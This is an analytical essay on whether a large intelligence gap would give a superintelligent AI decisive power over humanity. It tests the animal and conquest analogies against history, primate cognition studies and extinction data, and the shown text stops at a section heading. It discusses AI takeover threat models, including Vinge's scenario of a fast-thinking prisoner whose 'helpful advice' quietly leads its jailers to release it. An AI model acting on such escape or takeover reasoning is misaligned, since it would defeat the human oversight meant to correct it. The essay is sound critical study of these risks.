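# Does a large gap in intelligence give decisive power? Testing the analogies with animals and uncontacted peoples

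## The argument and the questions to ask of it

Many people who think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous argue from a gap in intelligence. They point out that humans are neither the strongest nor the most numerous animals, yet the survival of most other large species now depends on humans. They also cite the small Spanish forces that, in the usual telling, brought down the states of Mexico and Peru. They conclude that an AI as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above other animals could defeat humanity, perhaps by means nobody would recognise in time.

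Versions of the argument go back to 1951. It is about whether an AI would have the power to defeat people, which is a separate question from whether it would want to harm them. Much of the case for caution rests on the claim about power, because if people could beat, contain or switch off a far more intelligent system once it misbehaved, they could correct a mistake in building one.

### The premises

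The stronger party is the side with more intelligence or knowledge, and the weaker party is the side with less, whatever their numbers or resources. An unarmed zoologist facing a gorilla is the stronger party in this sense, even though the gorilla would win a fight.

The lead can be in intelligence or in knowledge. An intelligence gap is a difference in how well two parties can learn, predict, plan and invent. A knowledge gap is a difference in accumulated techniques, tools and institutions, and it can exist between equally intelligent parties. A modern surgeon may be no more intelligent than a Roman physician, but she has a hospital and two thousand more years of medicine to draw on.

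With those terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People may build a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task.
2. Where one party has been far ahead of another in intelligence or knowledge, the stronger party has usually prevailed, even against greater numbers, larger bodies or home ground.
3. The gap caused those outcomes and did not merely accompany them.
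4. The gap between a superintelligence and humanity would be of the same kind and at least as large.
5. Nothing about the human position would stop the same cause from having the same effect.
6. Therefore a superintelligence could prevail over humanity, even if humanity resisted.

Short versions of the argument tend to consist of a list of past victories and the conclusion. They leave out three steps that the conclusion depends on: that the gap in intelligence caused the victories, that an AI's lead would be a gap of the same kind, and that humans have no defence which the earlier losers lacked. Someone can accept every victory on the list and still reject the conclusion because they doubt one of these steps.

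### What the argument might prove

People draw three different conclusions from these premises, sometimes within one paragraph.

The least demanding claim is that a far more intelligent party can do harm. This is easy to establish, because doing harm does not require greater intelligence. A hippopotamus can kill a hunter who has a rifle, and a virus, which has no intelligence, can kill millions of people. An AI system can also cause damage without being superintelligent, so an example of an AI causing damage is weak evidence for any stronger claim.

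Prevailing against resistance is much harder, because the other side uses everything it has, learns from its early losses and looks for allies. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to prevail against everyone else even when they resist. The conclusion in the list above is that a superintelligence could gain such an advantage.

People also conclude that the stronger party could win by methods the weaker party cannot understand. This is logically independent of the claim about winning. A village may understand artillery shells but be unable to stop them, and a method the villagers don't understand may fail. If the claim about methods is true, defenders cannot make themselves safe by listing the attacks they can think of and blocking each one.

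What the victor does after winning is a separate question. Harm means damaging the weaker party, control means directing what it does, and elimination means ending its existence. Humans control cattle and eliminated the dodo. Citing both as proof of the same thing confuses two outcomes that would mean very different futures for people.

### Where the argument came from

In a BBC talk of 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Alan Turing likened the prospect of thinking machines to the possibility that humans "might be superseded by the pig or the rat". This reverses the modern analogy by putting the machines, rather than humans, in the place of the animals. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* takes the line as a dry joke about people's fear of machines, and the tone supports that reading. But Turing made a similar prediction elsewhere that year, quoted in Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline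 *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He said that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines "to take control". His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He did not describe a struggle, but for the takeover itself he referred his audience to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872.

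I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how a large gap in intelligence might open. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Whether the result was a utopia or the extermination of humanity would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and he thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings. His better-known version of the argument, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again, leaving human intelligence far behind.

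This argument starts from a definition and doesn't rely on an analogy. It also doesn't address what a far more intelligent machine could do to anyone. Good's passage comes closest in its proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not offering the argument as a reason to hold back.

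The animal comparison in its present form appears in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Animals adapt, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. Humans can run the trial in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from humans as radically as humans differ from the lower animals. Vinge added that Good's machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Read strictly, this means only that the weaker party could not command the stronger, and it does not settle whether the stronger could defeat the weaker.

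Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. This is an early argument that the stronger party could use methods the weaker party cannot follow, since the jailers would act on the advice without seeing where it led. At that ratio, one minute for the jailers gives the prisoner almost two years to plan. But a prisoner who needs the jailers to act must also wait while they read the advice, discuss it and fetch the key, which could take centuries of the prisoner's time. Vinge regarded speed as the lesser advantage and called it "weak superhumanity". He suggested that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight, and that a mind superhuman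 in the stronger sense would differ from ours as ours does from the dog's.

He thought extinction was possible but perhaps not the most frightening outcome. Human-level minds might survive as components inside larger systems, and he pointed to the various ways people treat animals. He admitted that he had "only analogies to point to" when considering what would happen just after machines overtook humans.

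In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the claim about victory its technical term, "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead in technology and other resources that would allow its holder to dominate the world completely. Intelligence may be the way a party gains such a lead, but it is not the lead itself. The lead is also measured against everyone else, including other AIs, so a system could be far more intelligent than any human and have no decisive advantage if rivals of similar ability were close behind it. Bostrom used the animal comparison too, arguing that human fate could come to depend on a superintelligence just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

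Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, developed that comparison into the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that became human, and gorillas' future now depends on what humans permit. Russell's problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contains machines of substantially greater intelligence. Unlike the bare comparison with animals, his version has the weaker party create the stronger one, although gorillas had no say in the design of humans. The gorilla case is also an example of control rather than extinction, since gorillas are endangered but still exist.

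The most forceful statement of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. The first chapter, *Humanity's Special Power*, covers what intelligence is, whether machines can exceed humans in it, and whether it has a practical ceiling. It again compares humans with other species and treats intelligence as the power that sets humans apart. The sixth chapter, *We'd Lose*, covers how an AI could beat humanity in a fight, how a system inside a computer could threaten anyone, and whether a superintelligence would need a long time to develop a decisive technological advantage. Russell had asked whether humans could stay in charge. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that they could not and would lose a fight over it. That prediction needs more support than Russell's open question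 did, but the comparison with animals is the same.

### How to judge an argument from analogy

An argument from analogy reasons from a known case, the source, to an unknown one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target also has that feature or a similar one. In the gorilla problem, the source is humans and gorillas, the target is a superintelligence and humans, and the further feature is that the less intelligent side lives at the mercy of the other.

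Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. The differences between computers and people, or between people and gorillas, are therefore no objection to the analogy. The relation to test here is between a lead in intelligence and power over others.

Counting resemblances will not test the argument. Philosophers have looked for a general rule by which each shared feature adds some support and each difference takes some away, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has found an acceptable one. Peter Achinstein illustrated the problem with swans. Among swans, "has the same colour as" behaves logically like "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour commonly gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent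 lines do the same, because this logical resemblance has nothing to do with why swans gather.

In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed that the features two cases share must be causally connected, in the source case, to the feature one wants to infer. The encyclopedia entry treats this as sound in spirit but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electrical fluid studied in laboratories, and guessed that lightning, like the fluid, would be attracted by pointed metal. He was right, though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this one. But Franklin ended his list with a call for the experiment. Nobody can test humanity against a superintelligence before deciding whether to build one, so the argument about AI has to rely much more on an account of causes than Franklin's did.

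Paul Bartha's 2010 version of the test is the most useful one here. It requires a clear connection, within the source case, between the shared features and the outcome. It also requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target case, which means that no critical difference separates the two. Short versions of the argument don't show that either condition is met. To meet them, someone who reasons from gorillas has to explain, step by step, how human intelligence led to human dominance, and then show that each step could happen again with humans on the losing side.

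Courts apply the second condition. In 1932 the British House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who had fallen ill after drinking from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. Judges later extended the principle to a firm whose careless repairs had caused a lift to collapse. They refused to extend it to a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its defects. A crane resembles a lift far more than a lift resembles a bottle of ginger beer, but the chance to inspect decided the matter because the maker's duty rested on the consumer having had no such chance.

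A shared feature can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago than it is now, so ancient Mars was less like Antarctica, but it is the better candidate for life because cold works against life. Similarly, if the stronger party in a conquest was badly short of supplies, its resemblance to an AI that starts with few resources should not count as one more point in favor of the analogy. A shortage hinders the stronger party in both cases, and the conqueror won despite it or because someone else provided what was missing.

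How strong an analogy must be depends on the conclusion drawn from it. The encyclopedia entry notes that calling a hypothesis plausible can mean either that it has some degree of probability or that it deserves serious investigation. One good source case can be enough to make a danger worth investigating, but it cannot by itself make a particular outcome likely. A weaker conclusion also needs less support, so a case that supports "a superintelligence could do great harm" may fall well short of supporting "humanity would lose".

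### The seven questions

Applied to history, these rules come down to seven questions for any source case. The same seven apply to AI.

1. What exactly was the gap? A lead in intelligence and a lead in knowledge may behave differently, and both can hide behind a word like "advanced". Campanella (2024), for instance, identifies complex language as the quintessential feature that sets humans apart from other species, including highly intelligent ones such as octopuses. On that view, intelligence alone does not explain the human position.

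2. What else did the stronger party have? Numbers, allies, money, time and luck can each decide a contest. If a victory needed one of these as well as the gap, the target case must contain something that does the same work.

3. What did the stronger party want? A weaker party may survive because nobody could destroy it, because nobody cared to, or because somebody took the trouble to protect it. Only survival of the first kind counts against the stronger party's power. The intentions of the victors need the same care, since people have ruined things that they never meant to touch.

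4. How long did it take? A defeat that unfolds over centuries leaves the losing side time to learn and copy, if it is able to. Vinge expected the change he described to come "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and a slow source case gives little support for a fast target.

5. Was the result harm, control or elimination? Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, and a case may move from one to another over time.

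6. What did the weaker party understand? It may have grasped what was happening and lacked the means to stop it, or misread the danger until too late, or had no concept of the weapon at all. The claim about incomprehensible methods needs cases of the last sort.

7. Which cases with a similar gap ended differently? Without them nobody can tell whether the gap produced the outcome, or how reliably it does so.

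A writer who skips the last question can wrongly conclude from a single battle that industrial knowledge wins wars against those who lack it. In September 1898, at Omdurman in Sudan, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery fought the army of the Mahdist state. The British and Egyptians lost about fifty dead, the Sudanese around ten thousand. But in March 1896 an Italian army had lost so heavily to Emperor Menelik II's forces at Adwa, in northern Ethiopia, that Italy recognised Ethiopian independence the same year. Italy could manufacture modern rifles and cannon and Ethiopia could not, so the knowledge gap resembled Britain's lead over the Mahdists. However, Menelik had spent years buying European rifles, some from Italy itself, and he brought a much larger army to the field.

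A list of victories by the stronger party would include Omdurman but omit Adwa. A reader could not tell from such a list how often the stronger party wins, because ten victories could come from ten attempts or from a hundred. The reader would also mistake the cause of the victories. Together, the two battles suggest that having enough modern weapons mattered more than knowing how to make them, and a weaker party with something to sell could buy weapons.

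## Is the gap one of intelligence or of accumulated knowledge?

Humans have brains roughly three times the size of a great ape's, and they also have tools, techniques and institutions built up over generations. People who use gorillas as an analogy for AI usually attribute human power over them to the brain. But a keeper with a tranquilliser gun has both advantages over a gorilla, so the encounter doesn't show how much of her power comes from her own intelligence and how much from the work of chemists and gunsmiths.

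An AI could lead humans in intelligence without leading in accumulated knowledge, because it might have a better mind than any person's but no civilisation of its own. Jebari and Lundborg (2018) make the same distinction in *The intelligence explosion revisited* when they assess the claim that AI threatens human existence. They use "intelligence" for an individual's cognitive capacity and "techne" for a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology.

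### Alice and Bob

Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), argues that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge. She compares Alice, a genius living in the stone age, with Bob, an ordinary American of the 21st century. Fetching one pot of water could take Alice a whole day, whereas Bob can buy drinks shipped from other continents, as well as furniture, electronics and information. Most of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, not from his own. Bob also lives among people who coordinate far better. He has banks and instant messaging, whereas Alice might have, at most, an occasional meeting of several tribes.

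Grace adds that geniuses alive today live much like the people around them. She concludes that a machine with human-level intelligence and nothing else should achieve about as much as Alice, which is almost nothing ("A piece of rope after millions of lifetimes").

However, Alice and Bob are both human, so the comparison varies knowledge while keeping the type of brain roughly constant. It shows that knowledge makes an enormous difference, but not what would happen if knowledge stayed constant and the mind improved far beyond the human range.

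Grace's other comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, and most of that labour was still needed after John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, joined. Grace thinks it plausible that a few particular people saved the project from taking twice as much labour, though her candidates were mostly running things rather than doing science. She argues that someone who expects an entity somewhat smarter than a person to invent better weapons than such a project is comparing an individual with a society, and is wrong "by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

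That factor needs care, because most of the hundred thousand people built and operated the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Suppose the project took three years, or 300,000 person-years. A mind that did one person's work a million times faster, the ratio in Vinge's story of the prisoner, would finish in under four months if all the work were thinking, but little of it was. The headcount therefore exaggerates how many minds the design required, but it also shows how long even a very fast thinker would have had to wait for the plants. Grace also allows that a single superior mind might get far ahead in a field where few people work, or where progress depends on the few most capable.

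### Children and apes on the same tests

If humans have better brains all round, young children should beat apes at every kind of mental task. If the human speciality is learning from other people, children should be ahead on social tasks and about level on the rest, at least before schooling changes them. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested these predictions on 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Each participant spent three to five hours over several days on the same 16 tasks. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. The social tasks involved copying a solution, communicating, or working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

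| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward out of reach | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling working tools from useless ones | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Guessing could succeed on most of the physical tasks but on only a third of the social ones, so the percentages are useful for comparing species but not kinds of task. The largest difference between species was in learning from a demonstration. Chimpanzees beat the children at using a stick and at adding quantities.

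Herrmann and her colleagues took the results as strong support for the cultural intelligence hypothesis. On this view, children have an early, specialised ability to absorb what their group knows, and most other distinctively human thinking grows out of it. They also noted that children did better than both ape species on three of the four tasks about causes, which fits the hypothesis less well. The human speciality might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

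*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) lists the 2007 comparison among studies that failed to match apes and children on testing environment, relevant experience, sampling, procedure and age. The apes were between three and twenty-one years old and lived in sanctuaries or a care centre, while the children had grown up in homes where people routinely point at things. Michael Tomasello, a co-author of the 2007 study, had earlier run a pointing experiment with colleagues in which the two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children. Herrmann and her colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism and measured how boldly each participant approached new people and objects. The apes were bolder than the children, so shyness does not explain the apes' low social scores, but they may still have had little practice at following a pointing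 finger.

Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test*, gave the same battery to 18 macaques and baboons, and the monkeys scored about as well as apes. If the tests can barely separate a baboon from a chimpanzee, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers on the physical tasks is weak evidence that their general intelligence is equal. Testing children at two and a half also leaves out years of brain growth, although it avoids the effects of schooling. The comparison of toddlers and chimpanzees supports the claim that humans are unusually good at learning from one another from early in life, but it does not show that adult humans and apes are otherwise equals.

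### What clever people fail to work out alone

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected cases of European explorers who starved or fell ill in places where other people had lived for generations. The explorers were as intelligent as the locals and better equipped, so they lacked only the locals' knowledge of how to live there.

Robert Burke's expedition set out across Australia in 1860. Burke and his deputy William Wills died in 1861 where the Yandruwandha people lived. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, a paper on theories of cultural evolution, neither advanced technology nor long exposure to the local environment was enough to help the expedition.

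Sir John Franklin's 1845 expedition in search of the North-West Passage is a less clear case, because ignorance of Inuit methods was probably one of several causes of the disaster. More than a hundred men died in a part of the Canadian Arctic where Inuit raised families. Cut marks on the men's bones leave little doubt that some of them ate their dead as food ran short. *Cannibalism*, a medical review, lists lead poisoning from soldered tins, botulism and scurvy among the proposed explanations. The land may also have been unable to feed so many men in one place, however well they hunted.

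Bitter manioc shows why intelligence may not be enough. The plant contains cyanide, and *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* retells Henrich's account of how people make it edible by long leaching and toasting. Nobody can taste small amounts of the poison, but they do serious harm over many years. A clever cook who tests each step by its visible results would drop some as a waste of time and slowly poison her family. The full recipe can survive only if people copy it without knowing why it works. The same paper claims more generally that a population of modest intelligence, inventing and selecting practices for generations, can produce adaptations that no single genius could.

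Derex and Boyd (2015) tested that claim experimentally in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*. They had people and simple learning programs build virtual artefacts on computers, alone or in groups. Groups produced more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, and they did best when they were large and only partly connected to one another. But the participants' ability to reason was also important in producing innovations, so the innovations did not come from copying alone.

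### The dispute over Tasmania

If accumulated knowledge depends on a population to carry it, a population that shrinks or becomes isolated should lose some. Henrich argued in 2004 that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago. Its people later stopped making bone tools.

His explanation is a mathematical model in which everyone in a population of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but results vary, and occasionally a learner does better. The average skill then changes in each generation by

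−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where α is how far the most common copy falls short of the original and β is how widely the copies vary. A harder skill has a larger α. A large population produces more lucky improvements, and the next generation copies the best of them. The skill holds steady when N equals e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is eight times β, that takes about 1,670 people, and if it is nine times β, about 4,550. An island of 4,000 people could therefore maintain the first skill but would gradually lose the second.

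Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, replaced the model's strong assumptions about learners with more conservative ones and found that it largely held up, but that a related model, which other researchers had used to explain the appearance of modern human behaviour, did not. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that the link between population and technology depends heavily on how one defines complexity. Under the economist Herbert Simon's definition, population size matters much less, and the available evidence cannot show which definition is right.

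Critics also dispute the archaeology. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* cites a review of the Tasmanian record that found no general decline. The islanders lost simple bone tools but made more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. The same paper reports an experiment in which each new participant made a paper plane after studying the planes of one, two or four earlier participants. Among these groups, flight distance improved over the generations only when participants studied one person's planes, and it improved about as much when people worked alone without copying anyone. Studying several people's planes may have overloaded participants' memories.

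Tasmania is therefore poor evidence that population size determines how much a society knows. *On the antiquity of language* also uses population size to explain why Neandertals had simpler technology than the modern humans who replaced them in Europe, who were perhaps ten times as numerous. The same doubts apply there. But these critics dispute only what makes knowledge grow or shrink, and none of them claims that one person could have invented the canoe, the clothes and the stone tools in a lifetime.

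### The long wait for power

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion of the chimpanzee comparison, dates anatomically modern humans to about 200,000 years ago, farming to about 12,000, the earliest known city to about 9,000 and writing to perhaps 5,000. People with essentially modern bodies therefore had no farms, cities or writing for more than nine tenths of that time. One participant remarks that if an AI took 100,000 years to work out how plants grow, nobody would say it had human-level intelligence.

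In a passage of his book *Better without AI* that another participant quotes, David Chapman concludes that innate intelligence does not explain human power. He writes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that human technology began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution. He adds that an increase in intelligence almost certainly did not cause the industrial revolution.

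Chapman's point about the industrial revolution is hard to dispute, but his claim about early humans is overstated. Another participant replies that anatomically modern humans already depended on cooking, grinding and other food preparation methods that they had to learn from one another. People had also settled Australia and the Arctic, where no ape lives, long before anyone farmed. Their power was small by modern standards but already much greater than a chimpanzee's.

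The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes a more careful version of the argument in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*. He accepts that humans beat chimpanzees at many mental tasks, though chimpanzees seem to have the better working memory. But he argues that humans got their power by acquiring symbolic language and technology that each generation improves, and a species can go from having none of these to having some only once. A superior AI could harvest more energy or store more information than people do, but people already do both, while chimpanzees harvest almost no energy beyond what they eat and have no external storage. Vinding therefore thinks the comparison misleads people into expecting a second leap of the same size. He adds that most of the first leap came between early humans and people today, through thousands of years of exchange between brains, so it is a bad guide to what one improved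 machine would do by itself.

The discussion's opening post makes a similar point using other animals. Chimpanzees are smarter than leopards, yet leopards often kill them, so superior intelligence does not generally win in the wild. The author suggests that humans crossed some threshold that chimpanzees have not, and leaves open whether there is another above us. Vinding gives reasons to doubt that there is another threshold in language or in accumulating technology. But he cannot rule one out in an ability that nobody has thought of yet, just as an observer of early apes would have had no reason to think of language.

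### Culture needs a mind that can use it

The cultural account is incomplete, because access to human knowledge would not make an animal powerful. A chimpanzee locked in a library for life would learn nothing from the books. Vinding himself says that any educated human can learn a good deal of physics and that no chimpanzee can. Using language, copying a technique accurately and improving on it all require mental ability, and Herrmann and her colleagues found part of that ability in children who could not yet read.

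Social learning and individual intelligence may also evolve together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Both groups lived in similar zoo conditions, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that, over many generations, chances to learn from others favour brains that also learn well alone. But one pair of species can't establish the rule, since the two may differ in other ways.

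Brains and knowledge therefore combine more like numbers that are multiplied than numbers that are added, so having one without the other gives little power. Alice had the brain but not the knowledge, which is why Bob is more powerful than she was. No chimpanzee is in Bob's position because, even in a library, it would lack the brain to use the knowledge there.

François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used software tool for building neural networks, brought this dispute to AI in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, and that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape". He thought an AI with a superhuman brain would probably achieve no more in the modern world than a clever person does. If it could, he wrote, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have exceptional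 power, and they don't.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered François Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His main test for arguments like Chollet's is to ask why they don't also prove that humans can't outperform chimpanzees. Chimpanzees also have bodies, upbringings and surroundings, and even the smartest of them build no rockets, yet humans reached the Moon. He also argued that human geniuses don't show what a much better mind could do, because the difference between Einstein and an average person covers a tiny part of the possible range. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's.

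Chollet had also cited children who grow up without human company and never acquire language. Yudkowsky compared them to the visual cortex, which develops badly in an animal that sees no light. This doesn't mean that the knowledge of how to see is stored in the light. Brains evolved in conditions where light was reliably present and children reliably had other people around them, so they came to need both to develop normally.

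His most concrete evidence was AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Human players learn from a vast store of recorded games and from stronger opponents, and no human who had to work out the game alone could beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules and no human games, and after three days of playing itself it was far better than any person. This refutes the claim that nobody can surpass an accumulated body of human knowledge without first absorbing it. But the program did accumulate experience of its own. It played millions of games in those three days, which was possible because Go has exact rules and a computer can play it without interacting with the outside world. A new drug has to be tested in a body, and the trial can't go faster than the body responds. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can quickly build its own stock of knowledge when trials are fast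 and easy to run, but it doesn't show how many of the skills that bring power can be learned that way.

### One AI, or a society of them

Suppose a developer builds one AI somewhat smarter than any person. If human power comes mostly from accumulated knowledge, Grace's reasoning applies. Someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, but not technology that is twice as good. The AI would contribute a great deal to some research project, and whoever paid for the work would own the results. Its owners would probably collect its wages. Its power would also depend on whether people employed it, listened to it and gave it legal rights.

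Even if individual intelligence matters more than accumulated knowledge, a modest lead in it may not give decisive power. Von Neumann was somewhat smarter than his colleagues and did not take over the world. Yudkowsky's examples of what an AI might do mostly assume a far larger lead, such as a brain a hundred times the size of von Neumann's that thinks a million times faster. But he also gives one case in which a modest lead beat large numbers. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, won a game against thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that human minds combine inefficiently. It probably is, but chess requires only one good move at a time, so thousands of players have little work to divide. Building a bomb involves thousands of jobs that people can do in parallel, so numbers help much more.

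The two accounts disagree most about a single AI with an enormous lead. On the individual account, it might work out in weeks what would take human science decades, while on the cultural account it would still have to carry out the trials from which a society learns. Even Yudkowsky expects such delays. He suggests that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but could not run new physical experiments, progress in AI might speed up only fiftyfold, which would still fit fifty years of progress into one.

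The cultural account gives more reason to worry about a population of AIs the size of a society than about a single AI. Humans overtook other animals through millions of people sharing what they learned. Developers can copy software, so a company with one capable system and enough computers could run a hundred thousand copies of it. Grace's objection that one mind is not a society would not apply to such a group. She accepts that AI systems that were together more capable than a large number of people could make great progress.

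Her best guess, she concedes, is that AI systems "easily do better than humans" at extracting information from what humanity has stored and at coordinating. On her account of human success, that could leave them in an even stronger position than the usual argument from individual intelligence suggests. AI systems already learn from far more text than anyone could read, but some knowledge is not in the text. People pick up habits by working beside others, and a factory contains its designers' knowledge in a form that even its owner could not write down. Grace expects AI systems to be able to learn such things too, if people give them the same opportunities.

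Henrich's formula suggests how a society of AIs might differ from a human one. Human learners lose skills because they copy imperfectly, but a computer file can be copied without loss. With α at zero, a population of one is enough to keep any skill forever, and no group of AIs would suffer the kind of decline he proposed for Tasmania. But large numbers help because learners differ, and one of them may happen upon something better. A hundred thousand identical systems that approach a problem in the same way would make the same mistakes, and they might discover little more than one would. Their developers, or the systems themselves, would have to make them vary.

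The remaining difference from the chimpanzee case is that people can use an AI's discoveries, as Menelik's soldiers could use European rifles, whereas chimpanzees gained nothing when humans invented writing. Grace argues that moderately superhuman AIs would add to the common stock of knowledge, since they would have no more reason to build a separate one than a household has today. But a household sells its labour because it could never produce alone what it buys with its wages. A hundred thousand AIs that could do their own research would depend much less on that trade, although they would still need someone to run the power stations and make the chips.

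## Checking the animal analogy against what humans have done to other species

The gorilla problem takes its evidence from one pair of species. Humans have dealt with many others, and the outcomes range from extinction within a few decades to authorities abandoning their campaigns against a species. Humans nearly always had the advantage in both intelligence and knowledge, so these cases can't separate the effects of the two. They can show how fast the combination works and against which kinds of animal.

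### The large mammals

At least 177 mammal species weighing 10 kilograms or more died out, either across a continent or worldwide, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The climate changed and modern humans spread during that period, and scientists have argued for two centuries about what caused the losses.

Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, compared human and climate explanations for the extinctions across 229 countries and smaller regions. Losses were lightest in sub-Saharan Africa, where humans evolved and no region lost more than 13% of its large mammals. They were heaviest in the Americas and Australia, where no human species had lived before ours; Uruguay lost 78%. Most of Europe and Asia, where Neanderthals and other early humans had already hunted, fell in between. Grouping the regions this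 way explained 64% of the variation in losses, compared with 20% for the best climate measures.

Sorting into three groups like this mostly separates continents, so the effects of any other difference between Africa and the Americas or Australia would also be attributed to the sorting. But South America and sub-Saharan Africa had similar climate changes, and South America lost most of its large mammals while sub-Saharan Africa kept nearly all of its own.

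Later work from some of the same researchers adds two points against climate as the cause. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* (Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 11 of the 57 plant-eating mammal species that weighed a tonne or more survived to the year 1000, while small mammals lost hardly any species. Earlier ice ages were just as severe but did not cause extinctions concentrated among large animals. Surviving species also declined. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* (Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs past numbers from the DNA of 139 living species and finds that more than nine tenths of them declined steeply.

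The human explanation for megafauna extinctions is most in doubt in North America. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, estimated human and animal populations from the number of radiocarbon-dated finds from each period. They linked three extinctions to hunting and found five others consistent with climate. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, analysed the same data with a different statistical method and found no relationship between human and animal numbers. Pelton, Mackie and colleagues (2022), in *Accurate population proxies do not exist between 11.7 and 15 ka*, objected that radiocarbon dates can't track either population over the relevant few thousand years.

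Direct evidence is also scarce in Australia, where archaeologists have found no certain kill sites. *Australia's First Peoples* re-examines a cut kangaroo bone that earlier researchers had taken as a sign of butchery, and concludes that somebody probably cut it when it was already a fossil, perhaps to collect it. However, Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues (2016), in *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, rule out climate change, the main rival explanation.

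The global pattern of extinctions makes a large human role likely, though not for every species. The extinctions were also slow. Svenning and colleagues reject the "blitzkrieg" theory, in which hunters spread across a continent and killed off its large animals within a few centuries, because kill sites in South America span about 10,000 years. Over that length of time, no hunter could have known that his people were wiping out a species, let alone planned it.

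### How few people it took in New Zealand

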